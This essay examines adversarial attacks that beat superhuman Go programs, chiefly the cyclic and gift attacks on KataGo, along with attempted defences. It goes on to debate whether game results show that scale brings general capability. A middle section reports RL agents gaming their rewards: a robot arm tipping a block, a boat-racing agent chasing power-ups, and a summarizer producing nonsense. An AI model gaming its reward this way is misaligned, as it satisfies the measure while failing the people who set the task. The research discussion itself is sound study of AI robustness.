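A strong player can teach a beginner to stop the cyclic attack by telling them to capture the small group inside the ring before the ring runs out of liberties. KataGo can't take verbal instruction, so its developers can only change its training or its network. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested both approaches in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, and newly trained attackers beat every defended program.

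The researchers had picked Go because it seemed an easy setting for a successful defence. The programs play far better than people, and an attacker can only make legal moves. One side's gain is the other's loss, so in principle a program can become safer against strange opponents without getting worse against ordinary ones. The researchers also knew exactly which attack they were defending against.

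### What would count as a robust program

Tseng and colleagues call a program human-robust if nobody can lure it into a losing blunder that a person would avoid. They imagine an all-knowing observer who watches the game and, at chosen moments, hands the decision to a player of ordinary skill who doesn't know what is coming. If that player would consistently and deliberately save games that the program loses, the program is not human-robust.

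They also ask how much computing an attacker needs for training. The upper limit is what the program's developers used, because anyone with that much computing can train an equal program, which would win half the games. The useful figure is therefore the attacker's computing as a share of the defender's. Finally, they ask how fast the program's results improve when it searches more, since a robust program should correct its own mistakes with more search.

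The table gives the attackers' win rates against each defence, by the number of visits the defender used per move. The attackers always used 600.

| Defence | Attacker | Attacker's computing, as a share of the defender's | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic positions in training, May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 13% | – | 47% | – |
| The same, December 2023 | Gift | 6% | 91% | – | – |
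| The same, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 13% | – | 65% | 27% |
| The same, May 2024 | Retrained cyclic | 9% | – | 75% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker in the series | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | New attacker ("atari") | 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
| Transformer network | Retrained cyclic | 467% | – | – | 78% |

### Starting practice games from cyclic positions

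In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, changed its training so that about 0.08% of self-play games started from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack. As Go players online found other versions of the attack, Wu added those too, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary, which had won 97% of its games at 4,096 visits, no longer won any.

Attackers kept winning games against KataGo when they continued training. The team that found the original attack resumed training its adversary against KataGo's May 2023 network and won 47% of games. By December, KataGo had done more than twice as much of the new practice, but another retrained attacker won 65%. In February 2024, Wu added positions from the latest attacks. By May, another attacker was using a larger, more oblong ring to win 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

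These figures show that more than a year of the practice had not removed KataGo's weakness. It is unclear whether the practice made KataGo worse, because each figure came from a different attacker and the last attacker may have been the best.

The attacker's 9% also overstates what the last attack cost. It includes all the computing behind the earlier adversary from which the new one started:

3,671 − 3,378 = 293 GPU-days of new training

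KataGo had trained for about 8,000 GPU-days since December. An attacker who already has a working adversary can update it with a small fraction of the defenders' compute, at least when the defenders devote so little of their training to the problem.

### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues trained one attacker from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet discovered rings, hoping it would find a different attack. Without using a ring, it learned to build a position in which KataGo offers it two stones with no benefit to itself, and it won 91% of its games against the December 2023 network.

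When the adversary captures the two stones, KataGo needs to capture one back. Most versions of Go have a superko rule, which forbids any move that would recreate an earlier board position. The adversary arranges the stones so that this rule blocks the recapture, which would usually be legal, and one of the adversary's dead groups then comes back to life.

This is a strange mistake for KataGo to make, because it trained under superko rules and one of the network's inputs marks the moves they forbid. Even without the rule, the gift would have gained it nothing. Wu found that the network's raw predictions in these positions stayed the same whichever version of the superko rule he set. He guesses that the network has learned to ignore the rule here because the shape is common and nearly always harmless.

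The blunder in the gift attack is only two or three moves deep, and search corrects it more easily than a misjudged ring. Kellin Pelrine, who had earlier beaten several programs with the cyclic attack, used the gift attack in March 2024 to beat the network playing with a single visit per move. *Adversarial policies in Go* notes that the attack needs more precision as the program searches more, and that people find it hard to learn.

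### Nine rounds of attack and defence

The positions Wu added came from known attacks. Tseng and colleagues automated the search for new ones, starting with the undefended 2022 network and its original adversary. In each round, they first trained the defender until its results levelled off. It played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest as ordinary self-play. Then they froze the defender and trained the attacker until it won most games or used up its budget.

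With 256 visits, the defender soon won over 95% of its games against each attacker it learned to counter, and it kept its earlier defences as it learned new ones. It rarely reached 100%, even against opponents that were otherwise very weak, and the next attacker almost always found another kind of ring. The rings differed in size, position and especially the shape of the group inside. People find these differences subtle and can defend against all the rings about equally easily.

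The last attacker in the series won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. To test the program against an opponent from outside this process, Tseng and colleagues also trained a new attacker that never played the intermediate defenders. Using 5% of the defender's computing, it won 81% of games at 512 visits, which is well into the superhuman range for the original network, and 4% at 4,096.

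The nine rounds gave some protection. The original adversary's training carried over quickly from weak versions of KataGo to versions with a great deal of search, while the new attacker's results stopped improving. If the defended program were allowed to search for longer, it would be fairly safe from an attacker that started from scratch on this budget.

The 42% is a better guide to the program's worst case than the 4%, because attackers sometimes get stuck in training. Three attackers in the series had done poorly against their own defenders, but the last attacker beat those defenders too. The 42% is too low to set a bound on exploitability, but it comes from an opponent that a competent amateur could beat.

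The practice also made the program somewhat weaker in ordinary play. It lost 66% of its games against the undefended 2022 network, with both at 4,096 visits. A network that spends 18% of its games on rings and bad opponents has less practice at everything else. Wu has kept the share much lower, partly for this reason.

### A transformer in place of convolutions

KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo all use convolutional networks, whose layers pass information between neighbouring points. A transformer, the design behind most language models, lets every point use information from every other point within a single layer. If convolutions caused the weakness, a transformer might not have it.

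Tseng and colleagues were the first to train a strong transformer Go program by self-play. It had 16 layers and took 563 GPU-days to train. At 32,768 visits it played at about the level of the best humans, and it won two of three games against professionals. *Vision transformer*, the project's page on the experiment, describes it as just short of superhuman.

An attacker retrained from the original adversary won 78% of games against the transformer, even at 65,536 visits. The original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% at 512 visits. Even a few wins by such a weak player are a sign that the transformer has the flaw, as with Leela Zero and ELF. The transformer also misjudged cyclic positions on boards as small as 11 by 11, and Pelrine reproduced the attack by hand.

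This attack took a lot of computing by the measure used for the others. The attacker used nearly five times as much in total as the transformer, and the retraining alone took about 400 GPU-days, compared with 563 to train the transformer. Tseng and colleagues accept that a much larger transformer might do better, but the experiment shows that a program can have the weakness without convolutions.

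### Counting liberties around a ring

Before that experiment, Wu had offered the most detailed explanation of the weakness, in the comments on *Go has been un-solved*, a 2023 post about the cyclic attack. To judge whether a group is in danger, a network has to know how many liberties the group has. The natural way for a convolutional network to count them is for each stone to add its own liberties to the count it receives from its neighbour and pass the total along.

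This works for a row of stones. If each of five stones in a row has one liberty, the messages travelling west from the eastern end are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the last stone has the right total. It also works when the row branches, as long as the branches never meet again.

Suppose a ring of stones has six liberties. A message that goes all the way round returns to its starting point with a count of 6, but it doesn't record that these liberties have already been counted. After a second lap the count is 12. The group looks safer the longer the network counts, while its real liberties are running out.

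Wu tested part of this by editing positions that KataGo misjudged. When he cut the ring so that its stones no longer joined up but still surrounded the inner group, the mistake disappeared. Small rings cause no trouble, since a few layers can take in the whole shape and such rings appear constantly. Large rings in danger probably occur in fewer than one game in a thousand. Between top professionals, they are rare enough that one every few years makes the Go news. A network that learned to count correctly around large rings would therefore gain almost nothing in training.

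He was more than 70% confident that this combination of convolutions and scarce data was the main cause, and said he had no idea whether a transformer would do better. The transformer's failure is evidence against the explanation based on convolutions, or at least shows that other networks can make the same mistake for a different reason. It doesn't weaken the explanation based on scarce data.

In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu describes another rule of thumb that fails for groups that form a loop. Players usually decide whether an eye (an enclosed empty point that helps keep a group alive) is real by looking at its four corners. If the opponent holds two or more, the eye is false. But a group that forms a loop can live with two eyes that both look false by this rule, a shape called the two-headed dragon, which also confuses human beginners. Wu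 now says that nobody is entirely sure why networks make these mistakes.

### Whether self-play is to blame

Tseng and colleagues think the most likely remaining cause is self-play, which exposes KataGo to a narrow range of opponents. Neither copy of KataGo builds rings to trap the other, so neither learns that they are dangerous.

The effect of Wu's added positions supports this. They were used in a few tenths of a percent of games, and within two months they had dramatically changed many of the network's predictions. Wu says the ordinary network was also basically hopeless at a famous problem from an eighteenth-century Japanese collection, in which more than a dozen stones are one move from capture but taking them would be a mistake. He then trained a network for a week on games that all started from that position, and it found good moves that centuries of human analysis had missed. The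 network could therefore learn the position, but normal self-play had never taught it.

Self-play can't be the whole cause, though, because networks trained on human games also have the weakness. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues trained a convolutional network on a million games between strong human players. From 24 games against the original cyclic adversary, they estimated a 70% probability of a successful attack on this network. People rarely build large rings either, so both kinds of training lack examples of them.

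Their main result was a hybrid network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. It was the stronger player, and the probability of a successful attack fell to 24%. Its mean squared error in judging the ring positions was 1.07, down from 2.58 for the convolutional network. If they used AlphaZero's scale, where a win is +1 and a loss −1, calling every position even would give an error of exactly 1. On that scale, the hybrid was about as accurate as calling every position even, and the convolutional network was confidently wrong. These were also fixed games, and the attackers had no chance to adapt to the new network.

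A commenter on *Go has been un-solved* suggested how limits in the network and in self-play might combine. If the network can't recognise rings in general but can learn to guard against them in one corner, the attacker can move to another corner. The network then learns to guard that corner and forgets the last, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. The nine rounds of training tested something close to this, and the defenders didn't forget. Each one still beat all the earlier attackers, but failed on the next ring because it had not seen one like it.

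The remaining, more general explanation is that neural networks learn a concept like this one case at a time. Wu points to the number of cases. Rings can be large or small, with a big eye, a small one or none, and may be racing to capture one group or several, each with its own liberties. Every combination can change the right move. Ordinary self-play covers the same variety for ordinary groups, but little of what it teaches carries over to rings. A person needs only a few examples because they learn that the ring can be captured and work out the rest.

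I think scarce data, poor generalization and network type each explain part of the Go weakness. The evidence for scarce data is the strongest, and it explains why the weakness arose. Poor generalization explains why it persists after the network has seen many examples. The type of network seems to affect how severe it is.

### The older trouble with ladders

Go programs had already shown a similar weakness with ladders. In a ladder, one player chases a few stones diagonally across the board. The defender keeps extending to gain a liberty, and the attacker keeps taking one away. The stones are captured if the chase reaches the edge, but escape if they meet a friendly stone first. Beginners learn to follow the diagonal by eye. Programs like AlphaZero have never handled ladders perfectly, according to work on Facebook's ELF OpenGo that Ju and colleagues cite.

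Ladders and rings are both long shapes where a detail on the far side of the board can reverse the answer. In Ju and colleagues' tests on human games, the convolutional network recognised ladders with 59% accuracy and the hybrid with 80%. Ladders come up in ordinary play all the time, so scarcity is a less obvious explanation here. (Strong players foresee the result and seldom play a ladder out, which may leave the network with fewer useful examples than it seems.)

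In practice, players can no longer use ladders to beat the best programs. A member of the team that found the cyclic attack wrote in the same comment thread that developers had built specific countermeasures against ladders. This was possible because a ladder is a single pattern that a short program can play out to the end. Nobody has found an equally simple procedure for rings.

### Could enough examples fix it?

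Tseng and colleagues draw one hopeful conclusion from their failures, which is that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing. Across the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. If researchers could find attacks with much less computing, they could train the program on a far larger collection of them, and perhaps new attackers would eventually find nothing left to exploit.

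Whether adversarial training can work depends on how many kinds of ring there are and how much training against some helps against the others. Nine rounds weren't enough, and Wu's description of the combinations suggests that the number needed is very large. But the fresh attacker's failure at 4,096 visits suggests that the remaining weaknesses are getting harder to exploit. An imperfect defence can still be worth having, unless the attackers are very determined.

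Other remedies would change how the program trains, and one family of methods trains it against a population of opponents. Policy-space response oracles, for example, find the hardest-to-exploit mixture of the policies trained so far, train a new policy to beat that mixture, and add it to the collection. A policy that specialised in rings could stay in the collection even if it lost to every other policy. AlphaStar's league of exploiters was a looser version of the idea.

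DeepNash, DeepMind's program for Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces, changes the learning rule so that self-play moves towards a Nash equilibrium. Stratego has a far larger tree of possible games than Go, so Go's size alone doesn't rule out using this method there. Tseng and colleagues also suggest letting the program keep learning while attackers study it, which would remove the advantage attackers get from a program that doesn't change.

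None of these methods was tried on a superhuman Go program in that work. I expect population methods and DeepNash to help with the narrowness of self-play, since they make the program more likely to face unusual strategies. But they would still store what they learn in a neural network, and if that network has to see nearly every kind of ring during training, these methods would have to produce nearly every kind.

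### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

Volunteers were still training KataGo in 2025, and its training site announced version 1.16.0 that April. In the Go Magic interview, which is undated but was online by August 2026, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. He still calls the research problem unsolved and thinks there will always be some configuration, with a large enough ring and the wrong mix of other features, on which the network fails.

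Around May 2026, a KataGo release listed in NewReleases' *lightvector/KataGo v1.16.5* added experimental support for training transformers, though the playing program could not yet run them. By early August, KataGo had released transformer networks for general use. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, from a company that sells Go analysis, reports much stronger analysis at about the same speed and fewer misreadings in complicated fights, but gives no results for cyclic attacks. Tseng and colleagues' small transformer is a reason not to assume that the new networks are immune, but it had a tiny fraction of KataGo's training, so it is a poor guide to how often they would lose.

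### The dispute over the word "superhuman"

*Go has been un-solved* argued that people should stop describing Go as a game that computers had mastered. Commenters objected that a game is "solved" only when its perfect play is known, which was never true of Go. After the post was renamed *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, the argument shifted to the word "superhuman".

One objection was that people had not really beaten KataGo, because they had copied a winning strategy that another program, trained much as KataGo was, had found using a sizeable amount of computing. The post replied that chess players also prepare with computers, and nobody says the computer won their games. It argued that the score is what counts, and that the person still had to understand the plan and adapt it to each game.

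Another commenter asked whether someone who played a simulated Magnus Carlsen, the chess champion, millions of times and found a flaw would be better than Carlsen. The author replied that such a search would surely find flaws, but that only another top grandmaster could exploit them. By contrast, players far below KataGo's level can exploit its flaw. I think this is the real disagreement, and nobody can settle it directly, because that would require playing a million games against a human champion who never changes.

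Tseng and colleagues' concept of human robustness avoids some of the dispute over whether KataGo is superhuman. KataGo is superhuman on average but not human-robust, since an amateur could take over at the critical moment and save the game. Both claims fit all the results, but the word "superhuman" alone doesn't distinguish average strength from robustness.

A match in July 2026 gives evidence about KataGo's average-case strength. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points. Son, in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, quotes him saying beforehand that "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game". He lost the first game after an unusual early move by KataGo made a month of preparation useless.

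Shin won the next two games, the last by 11.5 points, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). This surprised many people in Go, since some analysts had thought he might need six stones. He had spent months studying KataGo, but he won the deciding game by protecting territory and avoiding fights, with no sign of a trick like the ring. The result suggests the gap between KataGo and the best human is smaller than many had assumed, though three games can't measure it precisely. Shin said he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones.

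## Do these limits undercut the inference from scale to general capability?

KataGo is stronger than the best professionals, and it still loses to a trick that an amateur can learn. How much this damages the case for scale depends on what the case was. People who went from the game results to general capability seldom wrote out their steps, but the argument needs roughly these premises:

1. Existing algorithms, given more computing, reached superhuman play in hard games.
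2. The same method works on other tasks that a computer can simulate and score.
3. Skill gained this way carries over to tasks the agent never trained on.
4. An agent that beats the best people performs dependably.

The conclusion is that more scale brings general capability. Each limit bears mainly on one premise:

| Limit | Premise it affects | Effect on the premise |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-down games | Superhuman play in hard games | Narrows it for Dota 2 and leaves it standing for Go, chess and shogi |
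| Amount of practice | Success on other tasks | Narrows it to tasks where experience is cheap |
| Failure when the game changes | Skill carries over | Refutes it for agents trained on one game |
| Exploitability | Dependable performance | Refutes it |

Two of the premises don't hold for the champion agents of 2016 to 2019, so their victories are weak evidence that scale brings general capability. Scale might still bring it in some other way.

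### Who or what deserves the credit

Of these limits, the restricted games weaken the inference least. OpenAI Five beat the world champions at a version of Dota 2 with only 17 heroes, but other agents became superhuman at Go, chess and shogi as people play them. Even without the Dota 2 result, reinforcement learning had produced superhuman players. Critics objected more to the other half of the premise, that existing algorithms and more computing were responsible.

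The best-known statement of that idea, Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), appeared a month before OpenAI Five beat OG. Sutton, a leading figure in reinforcement learning, argued that AI research had repeated the same pattern for seventy years. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps at first, but then progress levels off and a more general method that uses far more computing overtakes the program. Many chess researchers had tried to capture how people understand the game, but the machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. The same happened in Go twenty years later. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract.

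Sutton's explanation is mostly economic. Over the few years of a research project, available computing power looks fixed, so adding human knowledge seems the only way to do better. Over a slightly longer period, computing becomes much cheaper, and methods that can use more of it outperform the others. He names two such methods, search and learning.

Sutton's claim is about methods, and he never suggests that a program trained on Go could do anything else. None of the four limits contradicts him, because a general method still produced these superhuman agents, even though they are sample-inefficient, brittle and exploitable.

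Gary Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, a cognitive scientist at New York University, had already questioned how little human knowledge the method needed. DeepMind had described AlphaGo Zero as starting from a blank slate. Marcus writes the abilities of any agent, natural or artificial, as

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here a stands for built-in algorithms, r for built-in ways of representing things, k for built-in knowledge and e for experience. A true blank slate would have no r or k and only a bare minimum of a, and would get everything else from e. AlphaGo Zero had more built in than that. DeepMind's programmers supplied the tree search, the rules, the layout of the board, the rotation and reflection of positions, and a convolutional network, whose design helps it recognize the same pattern anywhere on the board.

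Marcus contrasts AlphaGo Zero with DQN, DeepMind's earlier Atari program, which had no tree search and wasn't given the rules of any game. He suspects DeepMind tried DQN on Go and didn't report the failure, but offers no evidence. His main inference, that AlphaGo Zero owed some of its strength to the extra structure, is better supported, because the program's network was rated more than 2,000 Elo points lower without search.

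Sutton wouldn't count search as human knowledge of Go, though. He and Marcus agree about what the program contained but disagree about what to call it. One way to decide is to see how well each component works in other games. Rotating the board to produce more training data works in Go but not in chess, so DeepMind dropped it for AlphaZero, which made up for the lost data by playing more games. This is the substitution of computing for knowledge that Sutton describes. Tree search, by contrast, worked in three board games, and EfficientZero later used it in Atari games with a model it had learned from play.

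Marcus also wrote that he would be astonished if a version without convolution or an equivalent worked as well after comparable training. Tseng and colleagues' transformer for Go came close to testing this. After 563 GPU-days, it roughly matched the best humans, but only with a lot of search. In 2019, KataGo's convolutional network overtook ELF OpenGo, which was already superhuman, after about 513 GPU-days. The hardware may not be comparable, but the result supports Marcus's view at that scale. KataGo's 2026 transformers were trained at a larger scale and reportedly analyze games much better than the networks they replaced, which supports Sutton's view.

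The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton in *A Better Lesson*, a week after Sutton's essay appeared. Brooks argues that these systems still depend on human ingenuity, which has moved into the design of the network, the training procedure and the data. His example is the convolutional network, the standard tool for labeling images, which people designed so that it wouldn't have to learn that an object can appear anywhere in the picture. Sutton also cites convolution, as one of the few built-in ideas that modern vision systems kept.

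OpenAI Five fits Brooks's description well, since people who knew Dota 2 designed its rewards, item lists and training games. Brooks wants researchers to count everything a solution requires, including this kind of human work. By that standard, Rerun's smaller compute figure is incomplete because it omits the long first run that made Rerun possible.

The premise therefore holds in a modest form. A known learning rule with a great deal of computing produced superhuman players, but skilled engineers also contributed a lot, which the phrase "more scale" leaves out.

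### Other tasks that a computer can simulate and score

Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, drew up a list of what the method's successes had in common. He was working on robots at Google at the time, and he told anyone who asked whether reinforcement learning could solve their problem that it couldn't, which he reckoned was right at least 70% of the time. None of the conditions on his list is strictly necessary, but each one makes learning easier. OpenAI Five, which came later, met nearly all of them:

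| Condition | Go (AlphaGo Zero) | Dota 2 (OpenAI Five) |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly unlimited experience | Yes | Yes |
| A simplified problem | No | Yes, with few heroes and some scripted decisions |
| Self-play | Yes | Yes |
| A clean reward that can't be gamed | Yes, winning | Partly, since people added points for other things |
| Frequent feedback | Not from the reward, but search supplied a target for each move | Yes |

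Games meet these conditions so well that they are a poor sample of the tasks people want done. Irpan points out that most of those tasks fail the condition on experience. OpenAI argued that an agent can get enough experience on any task that can be simulated. That is true, and the premise is already limited to such tasks, so the need for practice narrows the premise but doesn't refute it.

The narrowing has also become less severe. When Irpan wrote, the best standard Atari program he knew of, Rainbow, needed 18 million frames to match a typical human score on the median game:

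18,000,000 frames ÷ 60 frames a second ≈ 83 hours

Three years later, EfficientZero matched human players in the median game after two hours of play, about a fortieth of the time Rainbow needed. Its test used 26 games, chosen partly because they don't require advanced exploration, while Rainbow's used 57, so the true improvement is probably smaller.

The requirement that a computer can score the task gets less attention than the four limits, but outside games it may be the harder problem. In Go, the program is scored on winning, which is exactly what its designers want. Irpan describes a robot arm meant to stack a red block on a blue one. Part of its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm learned to tip the block over, which raised that face without lifting the block. In a boat-racing game, an agent scored higher by collecting power-ups than by finishing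 the race. Salesforce trained a program to summarize articles using an automatic score of summary quality. The program that got the best score wrote nonsense, so the company used a different one.

Training was also unreliable. Irpan ran the same program ten times on balancing a pendulum, one of the simplest control problems. The runs differed only in their random seeds, and three failed. A researcher who sees a failure can't easily tell whether the idea is bad, the code has an error or the run was unlucky, and has to do more runs to find out.

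Other methods often worked better than deep reinforcement learning. Irpan notes that Libratus and DeepStack, the programs that beat professionals at poker in 2017, did not use it. Ordinary tree search on the Atari simulator easily beat DQN, although the comparison is unfair because the search could try out moves in the real game. Boston Dynamics' robots mostly ran on classical control theory.

He could confirm only two successful practical uses outside games, both at Google. One program designed neural networks by proposing one, training it, and using its accuracy as the reward. After 12,800 attempts, it had produced a design as good as the best then known. The reward was exactly what the engineers cared about, and small improvements showed up in it clearly. The other project cut the power consumption of data centers.

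Two years later, Chen Tessler replied in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works* that researchers had tackled most of the problems Irpan raised. He pointed to methods that need less data, methods that learn a reward from people's preferences, and agents that generalize to unfamiliar settings. The Atari results support his claim about data. He was too optimistic about generalization, at least for agents trained on one game, because in 2025 such agents were still failing on easier versions of the games they were trained on.

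Nobody has a good way to predict which tasks will suit the method. Marcus argued that success in one category supports only modest claims about others, with less confidence the more a task differs from the original. He described AlphaZero's category as two-player games with perfect information, no chance and a strict winner and loser. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar later succeeded outside that category, in games with hidden information and simultaneous play, though with different algorithms. Nim is in the category, but a small version of AlphaZero later failed to learn it with seven heaps. How easily a network can represent and discover a good strategy seems to matter more than the kind of game.

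### Buying skill with practice

The argument depends mainly on the premise that skill carries over from one task to others. Chollet (2019) disputes this premise in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argues that a high score on a task is weak evidence of an agent's ability to learn other things, because developers can raise the score by writing their own knowledge into the program or by giving it unlimited practice.

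To show that practice alone is enough to produce skill, he describes a program that plainly has little intelligence. It keeps a large table of situations, each paired with a good action. Given a new situation, it finds the most similar one in the table and takes the action paired with it. With enough entries, this program could play any video game well. But adding entries never improves its ability to judge which situations are alike, so it gets no better at handling situations outside the range the table covers.

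The number of examples this approach needs depends on how many details matter. If a situation consists of three quantities that can each take ten values, a complete table has 10³, or 1,000, entries. With ten such quantities, it has 10¹⁰, or ten billion. A simulator can fill a big table, but nobody can collect examples that densely for a task like driving, where Chollet thinks the approach fails.

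Chollet believed that the deep learning of 2019 was conceptually similar to this table. The comparison is unfair in that AlphaGo Zero's network learned something general about Go. Its short training run covered perhaps 700 million of the roughly 10¹⁷² possible positions, yet it still picked good moves in positions it had never seen. A lookup by crude similarity would fail at this, since moving one stone can reverse who is winning.

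He has a name for this. He sorts generalization into four levels:

- No generalization, as in a program that plays tic-tac-toe by working through every possibility. Nothing is new to it.
- Local generalization, or robustness, which means handling new examples of a familiar kind after dense practice.
- Broad generalization, or flexibility, which means handling a whole category of tasks, including situations its makers didn't foresee. His example is a robot that can make coffee in a stranger's kitchen.
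- Extreme generalization, which means handling entirely new tasks that resemble earlier ones only in the abstract. In 2019, he wrote, only humans and perhaps some other animals had it.

Playing a new Go position well counts as local generalization. KataGo's local generalization ended at the large rings that defeat it, which follow the ordinary rules of Go but hardly ever appear in self-play. Chollet also classes handling CoinRun's unseen levels as local generalization, because they are new samples from a known source. The altered Atari games required at most a small step beyond local generalization, and most agents did poorly on them.

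He also distinguishes situations that are new to the agent but familiar to its developers, who may have prepared for them, from situations that are new to both. Only the second kind tests generalization fully. DeepMind tested its agents on XLand tasks they had never seen, but it had written the program that generated those tasks.

Irpan gives an example of agents failing after a very small change. Researchers trained two agents together at laser tag, and repeated this five times with different random seeds. The agents learned to chase and shoot each other. When the researchers put a player from one run against a player from another, both did badly because each had adapted to its own training partner. OpenAI Five did better than these agents when people joined its team, perhaps because it had practised under varied conditions and against older versions of itself.

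Chollet thinks people readily infer intelligence from skill because the inference is sound for humans. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it within a few thousand hours using abilities that work for many other things. A program can reach the same level without those abilities.

Some of his evidence is shaky. He writes that ordinary players found ways to beat OpenAI Five reliably within days of its public release. OpenAI's record of the public games shows very few losses, and doesn't show whether any team could win consistently. His argument doesn't depend on this point, because a program with no weak spots in Dota 2 would still have acquired its skill through 45,000 years of play.

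The argument's definition of intelligence is also open to doubt. It treats intelligence as how efficiently an agent acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much it has practised. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that this efficiency is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it. The premise about carry-over doesn't depend on any definition, because researchers can test directly whether an agent copes with a new task. The champion agents of 2016 to 2019 either couldn't cope with new tasks or were never shown to.

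Chollet allows that deep learning might be capable of stronger generalization, but he argues that beating humans at Dota 2 can't demonstrate it. Someone who thinks scale leads to general capability can accept both points and look for better evidence.

### Beating champions and performing dependably

A person's win against a champion is good evidence of reliable skill at the game. A grandmaster doesn't lose to beginners, because the understanding needed to win hard games is also enough to win easy ones. The Go attacks showed that a program's results against the best humans are weak evidence of how it will do against an opponent who has studied its mistakes.

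Neither far more search nor thousands more GPU-days of training stopped the attacks. The pseudonymous writer gwern was among those who had expected scale to fix such problems. His essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) cites AlphaZero as having reached superhuman Go without "delusions", meaning stubborn misjudgments, simply by training a bigger network on better feedback. Two years later, the cyclic attack exposed such misjudgments in KataGo, which had learned in much the same way.

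It is less clear that general capability requires dependability. People have general capability, yet they fall for optical illusions and confidence tricks. An agent could likewise be useful across thousands of tasks even if a determined opponent could defeat it in each one. Exploitability therefore counts most against the stronger conclusion that scale brings capability people can rely on when someone is trying to make the agent fail.

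### Scaling one game and scaling the variety of data

So far, "scale" has meant more computing used on one game. Gwern instead defends the scaling hypothesis that intelligence comes from simple learning units and algorithms applied to diverse experience on a very large scale. The game-playing agents did not have such diverse experience.

His main evidence is GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI announced in May 2020. OpenAI trained it only to predict what comes next in a large collection of internet text. It had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor GPT-2. Given a few examples in its input, it could translate into English, do arithmetic, unscramble anagrams and answer analogy questions without further training. GPT-2 had shown only early signs of this ability.

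GPT-3 did not use vastly more computing than the game programs:

| Program | Computing (petaflop/s-days) | Training experience |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five, when it beat OG | about 770 | Dota 2 with up to 25 heroes |
| AlphaGo Zero | about 1,860 (OpenAI's estimate) | Go |
| GPT-3 | 3,640 | Text from across the internet |

The computing figure for OpenAI Five covers only the updates to its network. Doubling it to allow for the GPUs that chose its moves would still give less than half of GPT-3's total. AlphaGo Zero used about half as much computing as GPT-3 and learned only to play Go. Differences of two to five times in computing can't explain why one program does many things and the others do one. The variety of the data is a much better explanation, though the programs also differed in size and design.

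Gwern explains how variety in the data might force a network to learn general rules. A network adopts whatever solution is easiest to find, and on limited data this is often memorization. For example, the sums of two numbers below 100 fill a table of 100 × 100 = 10,000 entries, and he guesses that a network can store tens of thousands of such entries in the space that a general method of adding would take up. For numbers below 1,000, the table has a million entries, so the general method takes less space and further training favors it. If the data contain thousands of different tasks, learning each one separately is also wasteful, and a network does better by learning how to pick up a task from a few examples.

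Text is useful for this because predicting it well requires so many abilities. A program that guesses characters at random needs 8 bits to encode each one. Learning how often each letter occurs brings this down to about 5, and learning spelling brings it to 3 or 4. Getting "he" and "she" right throughout a text saves less than 0.02 bits per character, though any reader would notice the mistakes. People predict English at about 0.7 bits per character, and gwern thinks most of what we call reasoning is found in the last small reduction before that figure.

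This also shows how little the measured error says about abilities. For GPT-3 and its smaller relatives, he gives the error in predicting text as

L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

where C is the computing used in training, in petaflop/s-days. At GPT-3's 3,640, L is 1.73. A thousand times as much computing brings it to 1.24, a reduction of 28%. The formula is impressively regular, but nobody could say what a model would be able to do at 1.24. Gwern writes that as far as he knows nobody had predicted in numbers what GPT-3 would be able to do, either.

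He admits that the argument that perfect prediction requires intelligence had always struck him as something like a magic trick, because it doesn't establish what happens in practice. Training might have needed more text than exists, or networks might have kept absorbing facts without learning to reason, but GPT-3 worked, and that persuaded him.

The CoinRun and XLand agents support the same view for reinforcement learning with varied training. They also learned by trial and error, so the brittleness of superhuman game-playing agents comes largely from the tasks those agents were trained on.

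Irpan wrote in 2018 that reinforcement learning had not yet had its equivalent of ImageNet, the large image collection that gave vision programs features useful for many tasks. He thought that harder and more varied training environments might make learning easier, since an agent couldn't overfit to any one of them. He also suggested acquiring good general knowledge some other way and using reinforcement learning only as the final stage, as the original AlphaGo had done with human games. Gwern speculated in 2020 about a large pretrained model with reinforcement learning on thousands of tasks, including coding. In an October 2025 note, the page's editor called this prediction roughly correct.

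Language models later showed that more computing on more varied data brings skill at more tasks. This supports a claim about scale and Sutton's view that general methods win, but it was a separate discovery and doesn't justify inferring general capability from the game results. A hundred times more training on Dota 2 would have produced better play at Dota 2.

### How well the broadly trained models generalize

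Chollet's objection can be raised here too. If a model has read nearly everything people have written, most tasks it gets will resemble something in its training data. Its breadth could then come from an enormous lookup table, and the model could be no better at handling a truly new task than OpenAI Five was.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and once one of the strongest believers in scale, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that language models "generalize dramatically worse than people" (*We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*). He was puzzled that models did so well on hard tests but made so little difference to the economy. In one of his examples, a model fixes a bug in a program but introduces another, then brings back the first when the user complains about the second.

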